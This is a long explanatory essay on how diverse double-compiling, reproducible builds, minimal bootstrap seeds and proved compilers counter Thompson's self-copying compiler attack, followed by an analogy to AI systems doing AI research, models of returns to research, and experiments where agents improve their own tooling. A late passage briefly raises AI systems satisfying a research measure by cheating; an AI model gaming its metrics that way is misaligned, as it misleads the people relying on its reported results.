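Both compilers must also treat S as having the same meaning. The C language leaves some details open, and compilers add features of their own. If the source of GCC uses one of GCC's own features, T must support it in the same way. T doesn't need to support anything that S doesn't use.

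Finally, T must not share the flaw. Wheeler calls T the "trusted" compiler, meaning only that the tester has good reason to think nothing in it would affect this one job. T may be slow and full of bugs, or even malicious in some unrelated way. If one of its bugs does affect S, the files probably won't match, and the tester can investigate. The same condition applies to the computer that runs the check, the program that compares the files, and the way the tester obtained them.

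Wheeler wrote these assumptions in first-order logic, a standard formal language for stating facts and drawing conclusions from them. He used the program prover9 to find the proofs and ivy to check every step. A third program confirmed that the assumptions don't contradict one another, since anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

The main proof shows that if D₂ matches the suspect binary, that binary corresponds to its source. A second proof shows that an untampered binary will match under normal conditions, so the check won't keep raising false alarms. A third, smaller proof derives one of the second proof's assumptions from conditions that may be easier to verify.

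A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch. When the binaries differ, at least one assumption is false, but the tester still has to find out which. The cause may be an attack, an ordinary bug or a date stored in a file.

The proofs also can't establish that a particular T meets the conditions. Wheeler likens a successful check to proof in a court of law, which grows stronger with each independent piece of evidence. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two compilers could likewise share an accidental bug that affects how they translate S, and DDC would miss it. Wheeler accepts this but argues that a self-copying attack takes clever, deliberate programming, which two unconnected teams are extremely unlikely to duplicate by accident.

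### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as the second compiler. The binaries didn't match, partly because of a bug in how tcc converted certain small negative numbers. As a result, a tcc built by GCC used a short form of some instructions, while a tcc built by tcc used a longer form with the same effect. Bellard's to-do list already mentioned the bug, but Wheeler learned this only after laboriously tracking it down.

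The other cause was that tcc stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left whatever was already in memory in the last two. Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems. He also had to compare one library before the build packed it into an archive, because the archive format records the time of compilation. After that, the files matched exactly.

To test DDC against a real attack, Wheeler used two small LISP compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one with a self-copying alteration. Both gave the same result for a factorial program and reproduced themselves from the clean source, but they gave different results for a small login program. DDC matched the correct compiler and rejected the altered one, and a list of the differences led directly to the login program.

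GCC was much harder to check. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to check the GCC binaries in Fedora, a version of Linux, with help from an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora. He failed because the Fedora project hadn't recorded enough about how it had built them. Wheeler instead made his own binary of GCC 3.0.4 to test, and used Intel's C compiler as T. He chose this old version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile newer ones.

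The results again didn't match at first. GCC's binary contained the name of the folder in which Wheeler had built it, so he had to use the same folder name for the check. The build also relied on an outdated form of a standard Unix command. The hardest problem was libiberty, a library of helper routines. GCC's instructions described a complete rebuild at each stage, but the build system reused the stage 1 copy of this library in stage 2, so the finished binary contained code from two compilers. Once Wheeler forced a rebuild of the library, DDC reproduced the suspect binary bit for bit.

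This showed that DDC works on a large compiler in everyday use. It gave no evidence that other people's copies of GCC were clean, because Wheeler had built the compiler under test himself. He also left the assembler, linker and operating system out of the check, though DDC can cover them if the tester has their source code.

### Has trust only moved elsewhere?

If somebody hides malicious code in S itself, both the suspect binary and D₂ will contain it and match. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, not that the source is harmless. People still have to read the source, which programmers do routinely, whereas reading a large compiler's binary is impractical.

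Anyone who checks a compiler with diverse double-compiling (DDC) also has to repeat the check, because an attacker who can change the source might add a self-copying alteration to one version and remove it from the next, leaving the flaw only in the binary. According to Wheeler, the safest defense is to run DDC on every release before using it to compile anything.

A more basic objection is that T is also a compiler, which somebody built with yet another compiler. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* responds that replacing the suspect compiler with T would only move the trust to T, whereas DDC keeps the suspect and uses T to check it. To escape detection, an attacker must have altered both compilers so that they lead to exactly the same flawed binary.

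The tester also has the advantage of choosing a compiler after the attacker has acted. The attacker has to tamper with a compiler, often without knowing which other compilers people will use to check it. The tester can pick an old compiler, one for another kind of processor, or one written privately for the check, and can repeat the check with several. Schneier added that a really worried tester could write the second compiler for a homemade computer built from vacuum tubes.

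This answer is convincing if the compilers are unrelated, which is hard to arrange. Wheeler knows of one public use of DDC on somebody else's binary, by developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler. They built Mes on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and got the same binary every time. They later got the same binary with tcc. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components and all used GCC.

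### Why it took 22 years

DDC needs little more than a second compiler and a program that compares files, and other people came close to it long before 2005. Wheeler cites a proposal by Draper in 1984, the year Thompson's lecture appeared in print, to remove a flaw by compiling twice by way of a different compiler. Lee described most of DDC's steps in 2000. Neither pointed out that the result should match the original binary exactly. That observation lets anyone test a binary that other people already use, whereas the procedure alone only gives one user a cleaner compiler.

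Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested the comparison in a few sentences, but he never pursued it and eventually forgot about it. When the subject came up on GCC's mailing list in 2004, one participant wrote: "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Many experts thought the attack was undetectable, which probably discouraged people from trying. The work involved may have discouraged them too. The idea is simple, but Wheeler had to do a lot of tedious work to get two builds to match, and nobody had an immediate need for the result.

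### Reproducible builds

Much of that tedious work has since become a project of its own. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets the same binary, bit for bit. The usual obstacles, both of which Wheeler had run into, are dates and folder names that end up in the finished files. Levsen (2026) described these obstacles in *reproduce.debian.net*, a conference talk to developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

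Debian now runs a service that takes the packages it distributes, rebuilds them from source and compares the results. A package is a program or library in a form ready to install. Levsen reported these figures on May 9, 2026:

| Debian release | Packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs | Packages that run on any processor |
|---|---|---|
| trixie, the current release | 95.6% reproducible | 91.7% reproducible |
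| forky, the next release | 97.2% reproducible | 98.3% reproducible |

Security updates for trixie had a lower rate, about 83 percent, though they covered only a few packages. These results took about twelve years of work and the correction of 4,347 faults that had affected reproducibility.

Debian's rules had recommended since 2017 that packages be reproducible. In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The project's software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and can't be reproduced, or if it was reproducible before and no longer is. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers said developers could ask for exceptions. Levsen described reaching 100 percent reproducibility as a political decision, because the project would have to be willing to enforce it.

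Users of a reproducible package don't have to trust the machine that built it. Independent rebuilding would probably have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, where intruders swapped a source file only while the build was running. A rebuild from the company's stored source would have produced a different binary from the one the company shipped.

Reproducible builds don't catch Thompson's attack on their own. Debian's service recreates the conditions of the original build, including the compiler version. If that compiler carries a self-copying flaw, both builds will contain the flaw and match. But diverse double-compiling (DDC) can't work without reproducibility, so when Debian makes a package reproducible, somebody can then check it more thoroughly, which is most useful for compilers.

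### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to stop building from large ready-made binaries. Guix, a GNU project that distributes free software, used to build everything from about 250 megabytes of them, including GCC and a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Guix's manual describes that set as next to impossible to inspect. The developers first cut it to about 60 megabytes. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages now traced back to a 357-byte program.

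The program, called hex0, is about the simplest translator possible. It turns each pair of characters, such as 58, into one byte of the output file and ignores comments. Its own source lists its 357 bytes with comments explaining what each one does, so a patient person can check the whole binary by hand. For this reason Guix counts the binary as source code.

Hex0 builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds another, and so on up to a compiler for a simple form of C. That compiler builds GNU Mes, and Mes builds a modified version of the tcc compiler, which builds GCC 2.95.3, a very old release. Further steps lead from there to a modern GCC. If every source in the chain is harmless, a flaw hidden in an old compiler binary cannot enter the chain.

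The chain needs old software because newer tools depend on one another more. Since 2013, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, which for most people means an existing copy of GCC or Clang. Building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. The problem was worse for RISC-V, a newer family of processors, because GCC 2.95.3 doesn't support it and the first GCC release that does is written partly in C++. A volunteer had to add RISC-V support to an intermediate version. A small community does this kind of work. Guix counted around 100 people in its chat channel in 2023, up from two in 2017.

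The 357-byte figure covers only the ancestry of the compilers, not the other programs that run during the build. In 2023 Guix still used a 25-megabyte binary to direct the first steps. The chain also left out the operating system's core and worked only on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Zakaria (2026) ran into a similar limit after building a set of C++ tools from the same seed with Bazel, Google's build system. Bazel runs many steps through a shell, which was a ready-made binary that none of the new tools could replace.

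A Canadian project uses the shell instead. *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (2024) describes pnut, a C compiler that can be distributed as a readable script for any standard shell. In *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (February 2026), Huberdeau reported that pnut could build itself and tcc from only a shell and readable source files. Huberdeau proposes using different shells, such as bash, dash and zsh, for DDC. If each shell leads to the same binary, a hidden flaw would have to be present in all of them and have the same effect in each. Using several shells is easier than finding several compilers that can all build GCC.

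### Compilers with proofs

DDC and small seeds help show that a compiler's binary corresponds to its source, but that source may still contain bugs that make the compiler mistranslate programs. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) showed how common such bugs were. A group that included John Regehr wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. When one of these programs gave different outputs under different compilers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

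One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved mathematically that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. They wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof). Csmith found bugs in CompCert, but in parts the proof didn't cover. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle of the compiler, where most optimization happens. CompCert had none there, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

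Random tests are as unlikely as ordinary ones to trigger Thompson's attack, and CompCert's proof doesn't rule it out either. The proof covers CompCert's source code, which its developers compile with an ordinary OCaml compiler. A flaw in that compiler's binary could pass into CompCert's binary.

CakeML, a compiler for a language based on Standard ML, closes most of this gap. Its developers proved it correct down to the machine code, then ran it on its own source inside a proof assistant. The proof therefore covers the compiler's binary as well as its source. People still have to trust the proof assistant, which somebody compiled in the ordinary way, and the formal descriptions of the language and the processor. If a description is wrong, a compiler proved correct against it can still mistranslate a program.

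Wheeler wrote in 2009 that proving a compiler correct was quite difficult even for simple languages, and that a proved compiler might leave out useful optimizations. He still saw a role for such compilers as the second compiler in DDC, where speed hardly matters. A slow compiler with a proof could be used to check a faster one that has no proof.

### What remains to be trusted

The table compares the four approaches by what they let people stop trusting and what they leave.

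| Approach | No longer needs trust | Still needs trust | Main cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC | The compiler's binary | The source, and that the compilers share no flaw | Finding a second compiler and explaining mismatches | A few demonstrations and GNU Mes |
| Reproducible builds | The machine that built a program | The source and the compiler | Removing dates, folder names and other differences | Most Debian packages |
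| Small seed | Large inherited compiler binaries | Every source in the chain, and programs that run the build | Keeping old tools working | Guix and smaller projects |
| Proved compiler | The compiler's translation rules | The formal descriptions, the proof assistant and any unproved parts | Writing the proof | Mainly specialized software |

Reproducible builds have spread furthest, probably because they help with common problems, such as detecting a compromised build machine and tracking down faults. DDC deals with a rarer attack and takes more work to use, so it has remained uncommon even though it addresses Thompson's challenge most directly.

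None of the four protects against a flaw in the processor itself. Wheeler thinks DDC could in principle be extended to chips, but chips are harder to compare than files. They have small random defects, so even copies that nobody has tampered with differ slightly. Manufacturers also keep many details of a chip's layout secret, sometimes from the people who designed it.

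## How far is an AI that does research like a compiler?

An AI system that does AI research is like a self-hosting compiler in that both help build their own successors. The main difference is that the new AI may be better at research than the old one, whereas a recompiled compiler finds the same optimizations as before. AI progress could therefore accelerate, but only if AI systems get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Published estimates differ on whether this is the case.

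### What carries over from compilers

| Feature | Self-hosting compiler | AI system that does AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What the new version may do | Only what its source code prescribes | Things the old version could not do |
| Source of new ideas | People | People and, increasingly, AI |
| Does a better version search better? | No, unless its search runs out of time | Possibly |
| Length of a round | Minutes to hours | Often months |
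| Ceiling | A fixed point, usually by the second build | Unknown |

A compiler must preserve what a program computes, but AI researchers want a new model to behave differently from the old one. They can change its design, its training data or the way it learns. This makes their work harder to check. Go's developers could compare their translated compiler's output with the original's bit for bit, but such a comparison can't show whether a new AI model is better.

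AI has begun to supply some of the ideas for its own improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists early cases in which AI systems found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and ran experiments to improve other AI systems. It also points out that a round of such improvement may last months or years. By comparison, even Rust's slow compiler builds took only a few hours.

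A compiler with fixed source code soon stops improving when it recompiles itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) supposed that a program for speeding up other programs might gain 20 percent when applied to itself, then 3 percent, and nothing after a few more rounds. He knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement then, and he left open whether such a system would also have a limit.

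The limit for AI is largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that AI software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

### EURISKO runs out of steam

Yudkowsky contrasted the optimizing compiler with EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. EURISKO used rules of thumb called heuristics, and it could apply some of them to any heuristic, including themselves, to propose new ones. In this way it moved from the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes".

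Most of the conceptual work on Eurisko went into finding a notation in which heuristics could usually change one another without breaking. Lenat used the program to design computer chips and fleets for the war game Traveller. It became champion of the game without having played against a person before.

EURISKO could change how it searched, which an ordinary compiler can't do. Yet it eventually stopped finding useful changes, even though Lenat helped it discard poor heuristics. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. The program's changes to itself came from either blind variation or simple rules, and too few led to further improvements.

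Lenat drew his own conclusion and turned to Cyc, a long project to give a computer a large store of everyday knowledge. The failure of his earlier program shows that a program can be free to rewrite its own methods and still run out of improvements, though a single failure can't show which man was right about what the program lacked.

### Are people and their tools already one system?

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, imagined a team that would build tools to improve its own tools. The economist Robin Hanson asked why Engelbart had not taken over the world. Hanson raised the question during a long argument on blogs, which he and Yudkowsky later collected in a book.

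Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make its users 10 percent better at various tasks, some of which involve designing computers. People would still have to do the rest of the work, because a mouse can't design a better mouse on its own. Competitors could also copy much of what Engelbart's team learned. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

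Hanson doubted the figure. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 percent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. He also doubted that self-improving minds belonged in a category of their own, and saw no reason to call only changes to a mind "recursive". Many important innovations let people improve something they previously had to accept as it was, and each one opens up further possibilities. Such innovations could in principle raise the rate of growth, but he noted that this has happened very rarely.

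Yudkowsky replied that only the gain people can reinvest in making better tools matters, and that most office work contributes nothing to this. The history of compilers supports him here, since even a much faster compiler may add little to a developer's total output. But this doesn't answer Hanson's point about growth, because an innovation may feed back strongly into research and still leave the growth rate unchanged if the remaining problems are harder.

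Tim Tyler, who took part in the same discussions, believed the loop was already running. Computers help people design computers, text editors help them write text editors, and each kind of tool helps improve the others. He saw people and machines as one system that builds its own next version, and thought superintelligent machines would be the latest step in a very old process. He had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganize source code without changing what it does, and in his experience they had improved through thousands of tiny steps, with no sudden jump when a program acquired "insight".

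This is a fair description of how compilers developed, from NELIAC onward. One of Tyler's critics objected that machines had not written the code for any of those tiny steps, and that progress would look different if machines wrote it faster than people. Yampolskiy likewise considers building AI with ever better software to be at most an indirect form of self-improvement, because the people doing the building stay the same. Tyler's view still allows for a large change later. If people are the slowest part of the system, the system could speed up a great deal once they are no longer needed.

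### Chiang's locked room

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines, which would design better ones still. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against this in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen quotes Chiang's view that the idea becomes less plausible "the more we scrutinize" its assumptions, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

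Chiang pointed out that bootstrapped compilers need new source code from people before they can produce better programs. He imagined an AI program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times as fast as a person for a year. He compared this to locking a programmer in a room for a century with a single task, and he didn't expect a smarter program to result. He also saw no reason to believe that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350.

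*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, calls the compiler a good analogy but objects to the size of the improvement he considers. It argues that raising an IQ from 300 to 301 seems more feasible than jumping straight to 350, and that fifty such steps would reach 350. It adds that developers can make an AI model more capable by giving it more computing power, without understanding the resulting network.

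Chiang's locked-room argument looks less convincing than it did in 2021. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The problem was in mathematics, not AI design, but the result shows that a fast program can achieve far more than an average person would in a very long time.

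But the argument from small steps has a gap, because fifty steps of one point reach the goal only if the later steps don't become too hard. The philosopher David Chalmers used the same kind of argument to get from a slightly better AI to a superintelligent one. As Yampolskiy notes, Chalmers had to assume that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. In his later report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats this as the key issue and calls it returns on cognitive reinvestment. Economists have a simple way to model these returns.

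### When does research speed itself up?

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. If r is 0.5, for example, researchers have to quadruple that total to double efficiency.

In general, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as long.

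Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who get through the work twice as fast. The next doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

If r is 0.7, this comes to 1.35, so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second would take 16 months and the tenth more than 14 years. If r is 1.2, the factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before. After the same 12-month first doubling, the second would take 10.7 months and the tenth about four. If r is exactly 1, all the doublings take equally long.

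This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, though in practice some of them will duplicate each other's efforts. The usual model, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, allows for this. Write A for software efficiency and E for the research effort at a given moment. Then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Each doubling now takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling is about 6 percent shorter than the last when λ is 0.5, compared with 11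 percent when λ is 1. A lower λ weakens the effect of a given r, but the threshold remains r = 1.

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years. Economists call this a singularity, and it is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real. Davidson and Houlden avoid the singularity by lowering r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. If the limit is ten billion times today's efficiency, or about 33 doublings away, progress would accelerate for only the first five or six.

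### Why k and r measure different things

The feedback gain from self-compilation, k, and the returns to research, r, both have a threshold at 1, but k describes what happens when a tool repeats a fixed procedure on itself and nobody adds an idea, while r describes how hard new ideas are to find. A compiler with a k of zero could still belong to a field with a high r, because people might be discovering new optimizations easily.

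k and r also have different effects when they are below 1. If k stays at 0.9, the total gain cannot exceed ten times the first gain, whereas if r stays at 0.9, efficiency in the simple model keeps doubling forever, though each doubling takes 8 percent longer than the last.

Even a high r doesn't make progress accelerate unless the improved tool does the research, which is why Engelbart's mouse didn't lead to accelerating progress. Suppose r for compiler speed were 1.2. Each doubling of speed would then take 1.78 times as much effort as the last. If builds take a tenth of the developers' time, a compiler that is twice as fast raises their output by only about 5 percent, so the next doubling would take about 69 percent longer than the last. With the same r, an AI system that did all of its own research would double its research output when its speed doubled, and the next doubling would take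 11 percent less time than the last.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A company whose AI becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, but that doesn't give it twice as many computers for their experiments.

Suppose that research effort depends on both labor and experiments, and that labor's share is one third. Doubling labor alone then multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, rather than by 2. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.78/1.26, or 1.41, times as long as the last. If effort depended on labor alone, each doubling would take 11 percent less time than the last.

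In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the outcome depends on how easily labor can replace experiments. If AI researchers can easily make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, fixed computing power is not a major obstacle and the simple condition still applies. If they can't, the supply of experiments limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have set it off without any AI. The calculation with a share of one third falls between these cases.

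Software improvements might loosen the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that researchers could learn to predict large results from small experiments, design experiments that need less computing power, or concentrate on ideas that need little testing. How far they could go is unclear, because computing power and software have improved together throughout the recent history of AI, and some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on having more computers.

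### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers test each proposed change and estimate how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and uses the number of tests as a measure of research effort. It estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is compatible with values from about 0.5 to 1.1.

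Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimates of r were above 1 in all four fields. But Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress for each field and had to estimate research effort by counting how many people had written relevant papers, so it put more weight on the chess result. Software still looks much more promising than research in general, since estimates of r for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

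Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, adjusted Epoch AI's figures for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run. They got a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the simple model, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last at the low end of that range, and 39 percent less time at the high end.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first, at about 60 percent. They give about the same chance to more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one. The second forecast depends on more than r, because they expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast from the start. A lot could happen quickly even if progress then began to slow. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific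 numbers.

Epoch AI has since become more doubtful about such estimates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill again counted papers and got central estimates above 1, with the highest for language models. They then tried a different method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In their figures, software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, this gives an r of about 0.96.

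Ho and Whitfill then adjusted their estimates because computing power would stay fixed in a software-only explosion. The adjustment divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1 and lowers the last to about 0.32. Davidson and Houlden had already made a similar adjustment before arriving at 1.2, so the two sets of estimates do disagree.

| Source | Evidence | Estimate of r | Adjusted for fixed computing power? |
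|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | No |
| Epoch AI | Four other kinds of software | Medians above 1, very uncertain | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Epoch AI's estimates and judgment | 0.4–3.6, median 1.2 | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers in three fields of AI | Central estimates above 1, very uncertain | No |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | About 0.96 | No |
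| Ho and Whitfill | The same, with computing power fixed | About 0.32 | Yes |

All these estimates share serious weaknesses. Counting only papers in one field, or only staff at one company, leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill think this may make r look too low, because effort outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that estimates for AI usually measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the finished model runs. Economists have also tested Jones's model only on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an explosion would bring.

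The most recent work changes the model more than the numbers used in it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Jones's model has no strict limit of this kind, and Ho and Whitfill note that it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes, given enough researchers.

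Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the time it takes to complete one round of improvement. If every round takes at least, say, a month, only finitely many rounds fit into a year. Software then can't reach infinity however much each round adds, which rules out the singularity in the equations. Progress could still be faster than exponential, because later rounds might bring several doublings at once.

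The models also account poorly for how intelligent AI researchers are. An r based on efficiency describes growth in their number, and Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and for capability, and finds that an explosion requires both to be above 1. It also lists easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Compiler developers seem to have used up easy gains in a similar way with their early optimizations.

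### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. That puts it at a tenth to a fifth of the threshold, below Ho and Whitfill's lowest figure of about a third.

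Naam's reasons, as Smith summarizes them, are that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that each increase in its capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Another is that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he also doubted that running many AI agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains. He acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

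One of these reasons, that AI can do only short tasks, applies to today's systems and is weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. The evidence on acceleration has also changed since September. In November, the evaluator METR reported that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. The rising cost of progress is a stronger reason. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. However, r can be above 1 even as ideas become harder to find, as long as AI researchers improve faster than the difficulty grows.

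*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI will become good at AI research. AI has improved fastest in subjects such as mathematics, where people can check the answers and let it practice thousands of times. Patel thinks AI research is such a subject, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He expects AIs that do this research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year.

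Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected that most of the work lies in defining a good measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating. Patel responded with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Researchers had improved the data mainly by finding better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially, and Patel argues that an AI able to do machine-learning research could find such improvements too.

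Compilers are a useful test of this argument because people have always been able to measure how fast a compiled program runs and whether its output has changed. Compiled code still improved by only a few percent a year in most measurements, so a clear measure is not enough for rapid progress. Compiler developers also ran into the problem Wu describes, as the inflated scores on the Libquantum benchmark showed. But people were searching for those improvements, and Patel's forecast depends on AI searching far faster and more persistently than people could.

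## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own tools?

AI agents can improve their own code, their instructions and even the numbers inside their neural networks. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the changes also helped on tasks the agents had never seen. Whether the improved agents are better at finding the next improvement is much less clear, because researchers have rarely tested this directly. The two best comparisons so far showed one modest gain and one tie.

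### AI applied to toolchains

In May 2025 Google's AI laboratory announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error. People choose a program and supply an automatic test to score it. Language models then propose changes to the program, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

One of the programs was a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of AI models. A kernel here is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip, and this one multiplies large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into pieces. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

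Amdahl's law explains why the second figure is so much smaller. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3 percent, of its former time, which saves 18.7 percent. If the kernel took up a fraction p of the training time, the overall saving is 0.187p. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p = 0.053, so the kernel accounted for about 5 percent of the training time, and eliminating it entirely would have saved only that much.

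AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped make its own successors cheaper to train. But a saving of 1 percent adds little to what the next model can do. The saving in people's time may matter more, since Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel common in language models, by up to 32.5 percent. It did so by changing low-level instructions that compilers had already optimized and that engineers seldom touch, which is further evidence that compilers miss some possible speedups. Google Cloud later reported that AlphaEvolve's method of scheduling work in data centers recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average.

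The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a smaller loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent changes the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if a single test score improves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that about 20 of some 700 changes were kept. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent, and they worked on a model with twice as many layers. However, the agent and the small model were separate systems, so the experiment did not make the agent better at research.

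In February 2026 Anthropic presented a C compiler that a team of its Claude agents had written. The compiler was a separate program, and writing it did not change Claude.

An agent can also write a copy of itself. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus (2026) started with a 926-word specification that a language model had written for a coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned the specification into a working program. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification, and it implemented itself.

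Monperrus compares this to a self-hosting compiler that has reached its fixed point. His test for equivalence is looser than a compiler's, because he counts two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests, even if their code differs. The specification stays the same from one round to the next, so nothing in the procedure makes the second agent better than the first. The experiment also reproduced only the program around the language model, not the model itself, which does most of the reasoning.

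### A test for recursive gain

To find out whether a system has become better at improving itself, researchers have to compare how well the old and new versions make improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a round of improvement as showing "positive recursive gain" if it meets two conditions. The old version must have helped produce the new one, and the new one must be able to make either a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one or a greater improvement with the same resources.

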